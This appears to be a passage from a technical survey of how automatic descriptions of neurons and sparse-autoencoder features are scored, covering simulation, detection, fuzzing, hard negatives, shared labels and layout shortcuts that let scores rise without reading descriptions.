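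Nobody counted how many broad or context labels disappeared, so the direct evidence is a handful of examples, such as "spider web" replacing "spider" and "thatch palm" replacing "resort area". Some of these examples are less clear. For one unit, CSP first chose "miniature golf", then chose "green court" when labels from contrasting images were available. The pictures for these two labels reached 21 and 23 percent of the unit's maximum, so the score gives little reason to prefer either.

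The subtraction can also create errors. For a feature that responds to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals in similar habitats. Full subtraction removed so much of what elephants share with other animals that CSP chose "elephant tree", a plant. At half strength it chose "African elephant". On skin lesions, where the embedding model represented strong and contrasting images nearly identically, full-strength CSP had the lowest correlation of any method when choosing among the original labels. Half strength, with labels from contrasting images added, gave the highest correlation in that experiment. Contrastive examples seem useful, but the right strength varies and there is no established way to choose it.

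### Optimising for generated pictures

LINE, the labelling method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses generated pictures to find labels as well as to test them. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, half of them chosen for their high activations. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposes a new label, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on those pictures becomes the label's score. The language model then proposes one summary of the best labels, and LINE returns whichever label scored highest. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose mean activation over AUC because AUC often reaches its maximum and then can't rank the remaining candidates.

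This procedure tends not to select general labels. For one unit in a scene classifier, "weightlifting" scored 1.46 and "pool table" 0.88, while the summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66. That may be a poor summary, but even a good one would score lower than a narrower label whose pictures activated the unit more strongly.

LINE's CoSy AUC averaged 0.95 over six networks, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. Since LINE and CoSy used the same image generator, Zaigrajew and colleagues repeated the search with a different one. The AUC fell only to 0.93, so the shared generator explains little of the lead.

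They also measured the correlation between activations and SigLIP's estimates over a whole dataset. LINE averaged 0.047, ahead of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT at 0.024 each. These correlations are tiny next to an AUC of 0.95, and across units the two kinds of score were only weakly related. The exact level means little, because Bouanani and colleagues got correlations around 0.25 with the same SigLIP model on units with high average activations. Comparisons within one study are more informative:

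| Version of LINE | CoSy AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Best starting label, no search | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Full search | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| Top three labels joined with "and" | 0.96 | 0.072 |

The search raised AUC in all six networks but lowered the correlation in three of them. It evidently found labels whose pictures activate the units more strongly but that don't consistently describe the units better. Joining three labels raised the correlation by about half but barely changed AUC. Some of that gain may come from averaging out SigLIP's errors over several phrases, since the three labels are sometimes synonyms. But the correlation would also rise if many of the single labels were too narrow.

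## What do simulation scores miss when strong activations are oversampled?

The correlations that Zaigrajew and colleagues reported come from simulation, in which a model predicts a unit's activations from its description alone and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) proposed this test for language models. False positives and false negatives both lower the correlation, so the score should penalize labels that are too broad or too narrow. But the best-known simulation scores come from samples in which half of the text strongly activates the neuron, and a label that is too broad can get a perfect score on such samples.

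### How simulation works

Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 two jobs. As the explainer, it received excerpts that strongly activated a neuron of GPT-2 XL, with the activation on each token, and wrote a short description. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the network and gave the explainer the five with the highest activations. As the simulator, GPT-4 received only the description and some new excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The simulation score is

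ρ = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / (σₐ σₛ)

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the predicted one, ā and s̄ are their averages, σₐ and σₛ are their standard deviations, and n is the number of tokens.

One of the neurons in the project activates at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". Suppose its description is "the word 'stop'" and the text is "Please don't stop singing at the bus stop", where each word is one token. The real activation is 10 on the first "stop" and 0 on the other seven words, while the simulator predicts 10 on both uses of "stop" and 0 elsewhere. The real and simulated activations have averages of 1.25 and 2.5, standard deviations of 3.31 and 4.33, and a covariance of 9.375. The score is their correlation, 9.375 / (3.31 × 4.33), or 0.65. If the text ended after "singing", the same description would score 1.

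Bills and colleagues also had a more direct test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in their course notes *Automated Interpretability*. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the network's predictions change:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its average)

A score of 1 means the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 means they do no better than a constant. This test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. They also confirmed that people preferred higher-scoring descriptions, since some descriptions might predict activations in ways people couldn't follow.

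According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, over 1,000 of the network's 307,200 neurons got descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI interprets a score of 0.8 as meaning that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". Readers can easily overlook the words "top-activating". A high score also doesn't prove that the description made the simulation accurate, since rules that never use the description can beat the published simulator.

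Lee and colleagues repeated the scoring with a weaker simulator, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. With the original prompt, GPT-4's descriptions scored an average of 0.12 for random neurons and 0.23 for neurons whose published scores were above 0.35. The weaker simulator may explain much of the second group's drop from its published scores. But some drop was likely with any simulator, because selecting neurons for high scores favours those that scored well partly by chance in the first sample.

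### The chance of catching a label that is too broad

Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons for oversampling strong activations. Most neurons are rarely active, so random text may contain almost no activity to predict. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so no short description could fit all their activity. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts (five of each, according to Huang and colleagues), and these scores were higher. Oikarinen and colleagues note that two later studies of SAE features kept this top-and-random sampling.

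Oikarinen and colleagues imitated it with 25 inputs from a unit's top 0.2 percent and 25 random inputs. Take an ideal unit with activation frequency γ, and a label that fits every active input and an equal number of inactive ones. This label makes no mistakes on the top half of the sample. Each random input has a probability γ of being a false positive, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

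1 − (1 − γ)²⁵

Otherwise, the label gets a perfect score. The formula closely matches the simulations:

| Activation frequency γ | Chance of catching the label, by the formula | Share of simulations in which the score fell | Correlation on the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.8% | 92.8% | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 22.2% | 22.6% | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 0.71 |
| 0.0001 | 0.25% | 0.1% | 0.71 |

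The last column is √((1 − 2γ) / (2 − 2γ)). When the score is computed over every input, false positives lower the label's score by about 0.3, however rarely the unit is active. If the unit is as selective as a typical SAE feature, the sample usually contains no false positives, so the score usually doesn't drop. One false positive among the 25 random inputs lowers it only to 0.96.

In the running example, γ is 0.01. The next table compares the example's four labels on all 10,000 images and on a typical sample, in which none of the random images activates the unit or fits the label. We also assume that the labels miss strong and weak images equally often.

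| Label | Correlation, all images | Correlation, 25 top and 25 random |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Too broad | 0.70 | 1 |
| Too narrow | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Context | 0.63 | 0.90 |

On all the images, the too-broad and too-narrow labels score almost the same. On the sample, the too-broad label ties with the correct one, the context label scores nearly as high, and the too-narrow label comes last.

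With text, every token counts separately, so five random excerpts provide 320 chances to catch an error. But false positives are rarer among tokens than among whole excerpts. If they make up one token in 10,000, the random excerpts will include one only about 3 percent of the time. The top excerpts contain inactive tokens too, and one of these could expose the error, as "bus stop" did above, but only if the revealing word appears within a few lines of the phrase that activates the neuron.

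Oversampling is legitimate if researchers correct for it by weighting, as Oikarinen and colleagues did in their crowd study. But weighting can't make up for errors that a small sample doesn't contain. Suppose the 25 top images are weighted to represent the unit's 100 active images, and the 25 random ones to represent the other 9,900. In about 78 percent of samples, the too-broad label would still score 1. A single false positive would lower the score to 0.44. A reliable estimate needs many more random images, or a way to find the inactive images that might fit the label.

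The same weakness matters more when researchers optimise for the score. Atkinson and Feucht describe how Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that were easier to describe than its neurons. The search alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it to match the simulator's predictions. The resulting directions scored an average of 0.718 on top-and-random text, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that gain is probably real, but scoring on top-and-random text does little to steer the search away from descriptions that are too broad.

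### How accurate are the best-scoring descriptions?

Huang and colleagues tested the "all and only" claim on 300 neurons chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. For the "all" part, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and wrote a sentence containing each one, and they recorded whether the neuron activated on them. For the "only" part, they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the description. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95 percent valid, and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

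The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50, and an F1 (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.56. The neurons were inactive on more than a third of the words that fitted their descriptions, and half of the words that activated them didn't fit. When Huang and colleagues paired the descriptions with random neurons, the F1 was zero, so the descriptions did contain information about their own neurons. Descriptions about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

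Some errors suggest what a better description would have been. The neuron labelled "days of the week" tended to respond to days only when they followed "on", and it also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" in that position. Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to words such as "drastic" and "major". Huang and colleagues looked at 100 descriptions that missed some of a neuron's triggers and found at least six in which the missing trigger was the opposite of what was described. In most of the others, the neuron also responded to something coherent but unrelated to the description.

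Sampling can explain the gap between score and accuracy. Suppose a neuron activates on "2000" but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5 percent chance that any of the five random excerpts used for scoring contains it. The description can therefore have a precision of 0.5 and still almost certainly get a perfect score.

That accounts for low precision, but not for a recall of 0.50 on descriptions that scored well on strongly activating text. Recall was probably low because the sample also leaves out most of the weaker activations. The top half contains only the strongest, and the random half contains few activations of any kind. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowered recall as much as a strong one. A higher threshold might have raised recall, but it could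 only have lowered precision. Their precision measure also weights every listed word equally, common or rare, so it doesn't show how often a description would be wrong in ordinary text.

Among the 300 neurons, F1 and the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1, so within the best-scoring 0.6 percent of neurons, a higher score did not indicate a more accurate description. The score may still be useful in general, because every neuron in the test had scored at least 0.8, and a narrow range of scores can hide a relationship.

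Errors in these descriptions can spread if other researchers use them as references. Lee and colleagues tested new prompts for the explainer partly by measuring how closely its output resembled the published descriptions, mostly for neurons with high scores, because they treated a high score as a sign that the description was accurate. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, a simpler prompt that listed the strongly activating words beat the original on this similarity test. It also did better in simulation and in ratings by five of the authors, who didn't know which prompt had produced which description.

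### Do the described neurons affect the output?

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons do what their descriptions suggest. In one task, GPT-2 XL completes sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". The researchers replaced some neurons' activations on one sentence with their activations on the same sentence about another country. If those neurons encode the country, the model should answer with the other country's capital. The tests covered a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which appear in about 80,000 of the published descriptions.

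Replacing a single neuron never changed the answer in the expected way, so the tests replaced groups of neurons. In the middle and later layers, even groups had an effect only when they spanned several consecutive layers. The groups were chosen in one of three ways: by the scores of descriptions that mentioned the concept, at random, or by how well the neurons' real activations tracked the concept's words. On most tasks, the groups chosen by description did no better than random ones. Groups chosen by descriptions about numbers did somewhat better, but still far worse than those chosen by real activations. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that best tracked a concept produced 80 percent of the whole layer's effect.

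The groups chosen by real activations show that the layers did contain neurons with the right effects, and that the descriptions didn't help to find them. This is a good answer to the objection one could make that the test is unfair because the descriptions cover only inputs, not outputs. However, those groups had an advantage because they were chosen using the test inputs.

### Measuring precision with simple patterns

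In their contribution notes, Bills and colleagues credit team member Leo Gao with discovering the "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that descriptions were too broad. A year later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that the simulation score "disproportionately depends on recall". The description "stop" had scored highly for the "don't stop" neuron, an example that EleutherAI, an AI research group, also uses to make the same criticism. Gao and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific, as the sampling formula also implies.

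At the time, running GPT-4 on enough text to measure precision was too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead adapted Neuron to Graph (N2G), a much cheaper method that describes a feature with short word patterns:

1. Take up to 16 random passages that activate the feature.
2. Cut each passage to the shortest ending that keeps at least half of the original activation.
3. Replace each remaining token in turn with a blank, and turn the ones that don't matter into wildcards.
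4. Measure recall on 16 other activating passages, and precision on passages that match the patterns.

If a feature behaved like the "don't stop" neuron, the second step would keep the word before "stop", because "stop" alone wouldn't activate the feature. The patterns fitted some features far better than others. One feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

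Measuring both precision and recall also made it possible to compare types of SAE. Gao and colleagues' design keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations for each token. Its patterns had over 1.5 times the recall of those from a standard SAE of the same size and similar sparsity, but slightly lower precision. A score that mostly reflected recall would have missed the drop in precision.

N2G can express only simple patterns of tokens, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. A feature for sad stories would score badly even if a person could describe it perfectly. The precision and recall figures also don't account for how strongly a feature activates, and features that are active on most text are trivial to describe. N2G was useful for checking for a specific kind of error, but it could not replace testing descriptions in ordinary English.

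### Simulating image units

For images, simulation is cheap enough to cover a whole dataset. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, use the image-and-text model SigLIP to fill in the concept vector for every image. SigLIP turns an image x and a label c into embeddings, and the probability that the label fits is

P(c | x) = σ(a × (E(c) · E(x) + b))

E(c) · E(x) measures how similar the two embeddings are, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Oikarinen and Weng chose a and b to make the probabilities match ImageNet's class names and the broader categories above them. They set aside a fifth of the probing dataset for testing, and the score is the correlation on that fifth between the probabilities and the unit's activations. If a description combines several concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", the predicted activation is the weighted sum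 of their probabilities.

They cover the whole range because of an experiment on ResNet-50, in which they removed each unit in turn and measured the effect on the network's accuracy and loss for 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that most activated a unit accounted for only 0.26 percent of its total effect, and the top tenth of images accounted for 31 percent. Each of those 15 images had about nine times the effect of an average image, but there were too few of them to add much to the total.

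The experiment may overstate the importance of weak activations. To remove a unit, Oikarinen and Weng set its activation to zero, even if it is normally well above zero. Some of the effect on ordinary images could therefore come from losing that constant level, which no description could explain. Still, some units clearly respond to different things at different strengths. One responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so a label based on its strongest images would leave out the animals.

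Scoring every image solves the sampling problem. In the running example, the too-broad label would get 0.70 every time if SigLIP made no mistakes. But SigLIP does make mistakes, and like human raters' errors, they matter most for rare concepts. If it wrongly accepted 1 percent of the 9,900 images that don't fit the correct label, that label would have 99 false positives and would also score about 0.70. With the same error rate, the too-broad label would fall to 0.57, so the correct label would still score higher. But if SigLIP is worse at recognising some concepts than others, an accurate label for something it often misjudges could score below a context label that it judges more reliably.

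The calibration may add its own errors. ImageNet gives each picture one class, so a photograph of a dog with a ball counts as having no ball. These missing labels partly determine the values of a and b, which apply to every concept, including many that aren't ImageNet classes.

Oikarinen and Weng argue that the simulator should differ from the model that writes the descriptions. If both make the same mistake about a word, a wrong description can get a high score. One version of their method uses SigLIP to find descriptions, so they score its results with a different SigLIP model. But two models from the same family probably share some mistakes, which could give that version an advantage over methods that don't use SigLIP. The other version uses human labels to find descriptions, so it avoids this problem.

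## Why do vague descriptions pass tests against random examples?

In simulation, a model predicts an activation for every token, which is slow and takes a lot of compute. Detection scoring is an easier task in which the model uses a description to pick out which of a few short texts activate the unit. The inactive texts usually come from a random sample, and the model can rule most of them out even with a vague description.

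### How detection scoring works

EleutherAI tested the method on SAE features of language models in 2024. For each feature, it drew 50 activating texts from across the range of activations and 20 random inactive ones. A language model judge read the description, saw five texts at a time and picked those it expected to activate the feature. The score was the judge's balanced accuracy. At 2024 prices, scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would have cost about $125 by detection and $4,700 by simulation.

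Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) include a smaller version in *SAEBench*, a widely used benchmark for comparing SAEs. They credit the method to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Their judge sees 14 sequences of 128 tokens: ten random ones, the two that activate the feature most, and two "importance-weighted" ones, sampled with higher probability the more strongly they activate the feature. The score is the share of the 14 that the judge gets right.

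A rare feature will almost never be active on the ten random sequences, so a judge who always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 0.71. Now suppose a label fits all four active sequences and also a share q of inactive ones. Its expected score is 1 − 10q/14. The table adds the label's precision in ordinary text for a feature that is active on one sequence in 10,000:

| Inactive sequences the label fits | Chance of a perfect score | Expected score | Precision |
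|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.993 | 1% |
| 1 in 20 | 60% | 0.964 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 5 | 11% | 0.857 | 0.05% |

A label can be wrong about 99 percent of the sequences it covers and still usually get a perfect score. The test penalizes labels much more for being too narrow. A label that misses two of the four active sequences scores 12/14, or 0.857, the same as a label that fits a fifth of all text.

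*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a label that could pass this way. One feature in the language model Gemma-2-9B appears to respond to the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, labels it "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". If one random sequence in 20 fitted that label, the label would get a perfect score on 60 percent of SAEBench's test sets.

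Almost every 128-token passage contains a plural noun, so a judge who took the label "plural nouns" literally would accept all ten random sequences and score 4/14. But the same label could do well in a test on single words. If one word in 20 is a plural noun, the label would get an AUC of about 0.975 for a feature that responds only to plural nouns in algebra. A label's score depends on how often it fits a random example, which varies with the length of the examples as well as with the label.

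Judges don't always apply descriptions literally, either. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a feature described as "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". The two sample texts printed with it are news items containing phrases like "said in a statement" or "said in an email". Nearly all English text contains prepositional phrases, yet the description scored 0.84 on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts. The judge may have relied on "speech attribution" and ignored the rest, in which case the score partly reflects the judge's interpretation of the description.

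The same description scored 0.76 on fuzzing, a related test in which a judge decides whether the tokens highlighted in a text are the ones that activate the feature. Fuzzing should be stricter because the wrong highlights come from the same text as the right ones. However, the wrong highlights are random tokens, and EleutherAI found that judges largely failed to reject even those.

Cut-offs based on these scores can be very lenient. For one of its analyses, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) keeps only descriptions with a detection score above 0.7, to reduce noise from poor ones. On a balanced test, a description that fits every active text would pass that cut-off even if it also fitted nearly 60 percent of the inactive ones.

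A LessWrong post, *automating interpretability with agents 2*, manually checked the descriptions that EleutherAI's software produced for the first 50 features of a Gemma-2 SAE and judged 38 percent of them to have failed. Only some of these were too broad. Others were too narrow, factually wrong, unreadable, or about the input when the feature was about the output.

### Negatives that resemble the active texts

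The obvious remedy is to use harder negatives, meaning texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the neuron. For the neuron that responds to "don't stop", a sentence about a bus stop tests the label "stop" much better than a random sentence, which probably doesn't contain the word.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use similarity to search for such sentences. They find that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad and that close negatives expose biases in existing methods. This is the same bias that affects simulation on top-and-random samples. They also improved the descriptions by splitting each one into components and refining it in steps.

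EleutherAI had also tried taking negatives from similar features instead of similar sentences. An SAE feature's decoder direction is what the feature adds to the layer's activity when it is active, and features with similar directions tend to respond to similar things. When the negatives were the texts that most strongly activated the ten features with the closest directions, balanced accuracy fell from over 80 percent to about chance. But EleutherAI didn't remove texts on which the original feature was also active. Since similar features often activate together, some of the negatives were probably positives, and even a perfect description could have failed.

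Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by using only texts on which the original feature was inactive. They took 100 random features from an SAE for each of eight language models. For each feature, the test used up to 50 active examples, 50 random inactive ones, and 50 inactive ones on which a similar feature was active. Two other models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, wrote descriptions and judged each other's. The table shows the average AUC of the judge's ratings:

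| Writer and judge | Random negatives | Similar negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen writes, Mistral judges | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral writes, Qwen judges | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The AUC fell in all 16 comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.16. On average, the descriptions lost 30 to 40 percent of their advantage over guessing. This drop is large, but much smaller than in EleutherAI's test, where performance fell to chance.

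Harder negatives can also change which network or SAE looks easier to describe. When Qwen wrote the descriptions, Gemma-2-9B's features scored 0.83 against random negatives and GPT-2's scored 0.75, but both scored 0.68 against similar negatives. Delisle and Tan also compared standard SAEs with a version that leaves out the most dominant direction of a layer's activity. With Mistral's descriptions of the 100 GPT-2 features that most affect the model's predictions, the new version led 0.72 to 0.67 against random negatives, but the standard version led 0.63 to 0.62 against similar ones. But with Qwen's descriptions, the new version had a large lead on both tests.

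Part of the drop may come from the judge rather than from vague descriptions, because a judge will make more mistakes on texts that are hard to tell apart, even with a perfect description. Testing a few known-correct descriptions against the same negatives would show how much of the drop comes from the judge.

To estimate a label's precision in ordinary text from its score on hard negatives, researchers would have to weight the hard negatives by how often they occur. If hard negatives are extremely rare, a label that fails on all of them may still be accurate on almost all text.

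The same approach would suit image units. Few random photographs contain a spider, so a detection test with random negatives would rarely count against the label "spider" for the spiderweb feature, whereas a test with photographs of spiders without webs would. Bouanani and colleagues already collect similar-looking inactive images to help write labels, and researchers could use a separate set to score those labels.

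### 101 features called "plural nouns"

Many similar features also get the same description. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 SAE features from two language models that researchers had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82 percent of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" described 101 features in 18 locations across the two models.

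McCann measures how much a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 bits, or about 9.5. If n features share a label, the label leaves log₂ n of those bits missing. The average over all the features is 2.85 missing bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

Thirteen of the 15 most common labels in the collection behind these figures concern singular or plural nouns, subjects or verbs, and features from such a narrow field will share labels more often than randomly selected ones. But counting only exact matches misses some sharing, because "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three different labels.

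A detection score can't show whether features share a description, because it depends only on the description and one feature's activations. McCann proves that two features get the same score if they have the same description and are active on the same test texts. McCann calls the proof trivial, and it applies to any metric that compares one activation vector with one concept vector.

### Is a shared label wrong?

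McCann treats the sharing of a label by several features as separate from the problem of labels that are too broad. The two are harder to separate if a description is meant to fit all and only the inputs that activate a feature. If two features share a label but don't activate on exactly the same inputs, the label must be wrong for at least one of them.

In the running example, the too-broad label fits the unit's 100 images and 100 others. Suppose a second unit is active on exactly those other images. The label then fits every image that activates either unit, but its precision is only 0.5 for each. Evaluating the first unit alone on the whole dataset would reveal the low precision. Detection with ten random negatives would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding a false positive.

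The labellers' notes suggest that some of the 101 labels are wrong in this way. Some notes qualify a "plural nouns" feature with a context, such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts". Others describe the feature's effect, such as predicting "are" or "were". Two features can respond to the same plural nouns but promote different verbs, and a shared label then describes their inputs correctly but omits the difference between them. Only 70 of the 722 features have notes, so the notes can't show how many of the shared labels are wrong.

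Some sharing of labels is harmless. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 appear in more than one layer. McCann points out that features in different layers are distinct parts of the network, but they may still respond to the same inputs, and McCann accepts that some of this redundancy may be real. Giving the layer along with the label would distinguish features in different layers, although "plural nouns" would still describe an average of between five and six features per location.

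The remaining ambiguity matters more for some uses than others. Someone can use a correct label to learn what a given feature responds to, even if other features share that label. But if several features share the label "plural nouns", someone who wants to find and switch off "the plural nouns feature" can't tell from the label which one to choose.

### Comparing a feature with its neighbours

McCann proposes discrimination scoring, which tests whether a description can tell a feature f from similar features:

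1. Choose the k features whose activity overlaps most with f's.
2. For each of these features, g, draw pairs of texts. One text, t⁺, activates f but not g, and the other, t⁻, activates g but not f.
3. Show the judge f's description, and have it rate how likely each text is to activate the feature.
4. The score is the share of pairs in which t⁺ gets the higher rating, averaged over the k features.

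If "plural nouns" fits both texts equally well, the judge can only guess, and the score should be about 0.5. The formula gives no credit for ties, so a judge that rated both texts equally would produce a score of zero. Counting ties as half would fix this. With eight neighbours and four pairs per neighbour, McCann estimates that the test would cost about 32 times as much as a detection score.

The choice of neighbours is a weakness. McCann chooses them by overlap, measured as the IoU of the two features' activity. In the running example, the two units that share a label are never active on the same image, so their overlap is zero. The test would probably not compare them, and could miss the unit that shows the label is too broad. Choosing features with similar decoder directions, or with the same label, would work better here. McCann expects different choices to rank descriptions similarly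 but hasn't tested this.

One proposal that needs less computation is to divide each detection score by the number of features that share the description. The score for "plural nouns" would fall from, say, 0.95 to 0.009. This seems too crude, because it would penalize a correct label when other features responded to the same thing, and the penalty would grow as researchers labelled more features. Adding a meaningless word would also make the label unique and restore its full score.

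McCann didn't run either test with a judge. McCann also expects sharing to be worse among machine-written labels, but didn't measure it. He et al. provide some evidence on this from 2,000 features in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where they measured how often features with very different directions had similar descriptions. The rate was 15.9 percent for Neuronpedia's default descriptions, 6.7 percent for those written by Claude, and 3.7 percent for those from their own method. Repetition across layers can't explain this sharing, since all the features came from the same layer. But wrong details can also make a description more distinctive.

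### Writing new texts from the description

He and colleagues test whether the details are right by having a language model write texts that fit a description, then measuring the feature's activation on them. For the Dart feature, the model used Neuronpedia's broad description to write a text about putting a button in an HTML template, and the activation was zero. SAEExplainer's description named Dart and several of its components, and the activation on the resulting text was 135.5, above the highest Neuronpedia had recorded, 80.6.

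If the writer had happened to choose Dart as its example, the broad description would have passed. Another feature appears to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 had described it as responding to third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a text full of such verbs did not activate it. He and colleagues call this a spurious concept, but "hates" is such a verb, so the description is more likely far too broad than spurious.

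Failures like these are common. Generative accuracy measures how reliably texts written from a description activate the feature. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, it was 21 percent for Neuronpedia's default descriptions, 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 46 percent for SAEExplainer's.

A more detailed description doesn't always score better. Early in training, SAEExplainer described one feature as "HTML tags and their attributes", and none of the texts written from that description activated it. The next version specified the opening tag for a table footnote and also scored zero. The third named superscript tags and got a perfect score.

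Like CoSy, this test favours narrow descriptions, whereas detection favours broad ones. It also favours descriptions that list many possible triggers. SAEExplainer's training rewards a description according to the highest activation among several generated texts, so a single strongly activating text is enough to earn a high reward. The Dart text mentioned Flutter, `dart:core`, Zone, async and Future together, so its high activation doesn't show which of them mattered. Testing each one in a separate text would show this.

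Detection and generation have different blind spots, so it makes sense to report several scores. *FADE* (2025) scores clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness, which together assess the description itself, how the feature reacts to examples of the concept, and the feature's causal role in the model's output. The paper finds that methods relying on a single metric, such as simulation, often give incomplete or misleading descriptions, and that larger models and more examples improve the descriptions. Separate scores also make it easier to see what needs fixing, because a single SAEBench score of 0.857 could mean that a label misses half of the active sequences or that it fits a fifth of all text.

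## Can a score be high when nobody reads the description?

Random texts are so easy to reject that a vague description can pass a detection test. Some tests are easier still, because a rule that doesn't use the description can pass them. Researchers check for this by scoring such rules on the same test, or by giving each unit another unit's description. A different control is to run the whole procedure on untrained units.

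### Answers in the layout of the test

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such rules in fuzzing, where a judge decides whether the marked tokens in a text fit the description. Neuronpedia stores the results of many fuzzing tests. Chen took 500 random SAE features from GPT-2 small, with 1,001 stored runs, nearly all by two judges. A typical run has 20 texts that activate the feature and five that don't. The software prepares them as follows:

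1. It cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation. In 91.3 percent of these texts, the peak falls exactly on the centre token.
2. In activating texts, it marks every token with at least 0.3 times the text's highest activation. This gives 1.9 marks on average.
3. Inactive texts have no activations to mark, so it marks randomly chosen tokens. Their number is the average count of active tokens in the activating texts, rounded up. That count includes tokens too weak to get a mark in step 2, so inactive texts end up with more marks, 3.6 on average.
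4. It resets the random number generator each time, so the "random" marks land in the same places in every inactive text, and almost never on the centre.

The marks therefore give the answer away:

| How the verdict is reached | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Yes" if the centre token has a mark | 0.979 |
| "Yes" if the number of marks differs from the inactive texts' number | 0.969 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reading the description | 0.864 |
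| Llama 3.1 70B, reading the description | 0.812 |

The judges averaged 0.838 over all the runs. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. A wrong guess would affect only where the marks fall in inactive texts. If they fell at random, 3.6 marks would hit the centre of a 17-token text about 21 percent of the time, and the centre rule's accuracy would drop to 0.880, no longer clearly ahead of the judges. The counting rule is safer evidence because it doesn't depend on where the marks are.

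Other software has different faults. In 27 newer runs on features of Gemma-2-2B, the texts are longer and the peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule scores only 0.552. But the counting rule scores 0.981, higher than the judges' 0.794. EleutherAI's current software doesn't centre the peak by default either, but it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in an inactive text. Only 4.3 percent of activating texts have a mark there, so answering "yes" when that token is unmarked scores 0.978. Chen also found that this software tests each feature's description on 50 texts, ten of which it had already given to the model that wrote the description. SAEBench's detection test doesn't mark the texts, so these rules don't apply to it.

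There is a limit to what any rule that sees only the marks can achieve:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that activating and inactive texts have a given kind of mark pattern. If both kinds of text draw their marks from the same distribution, TV is zero and no such rule can beat guessing. This can be done by giving each inactive text the marks of a randomly chosen activating text. Chen derived this remedy but didn't build a test with it.

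### Getting the sequence right and the token wrong

Simulation, in which a model predicts activations from the description, has a similar weakness on OpenAI's top-and-random data. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most strongly activating sequences first. Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five sequences and 0 for every other token. Across 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations.

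GPT-4 never saw the order of the sequences, so it can't have used this rule. Chen also chose the rule after looking at the data. What it shows is how much credit is available for telling strong sequences from weak ones, without knowing which tokens matter. The simulation score splits into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

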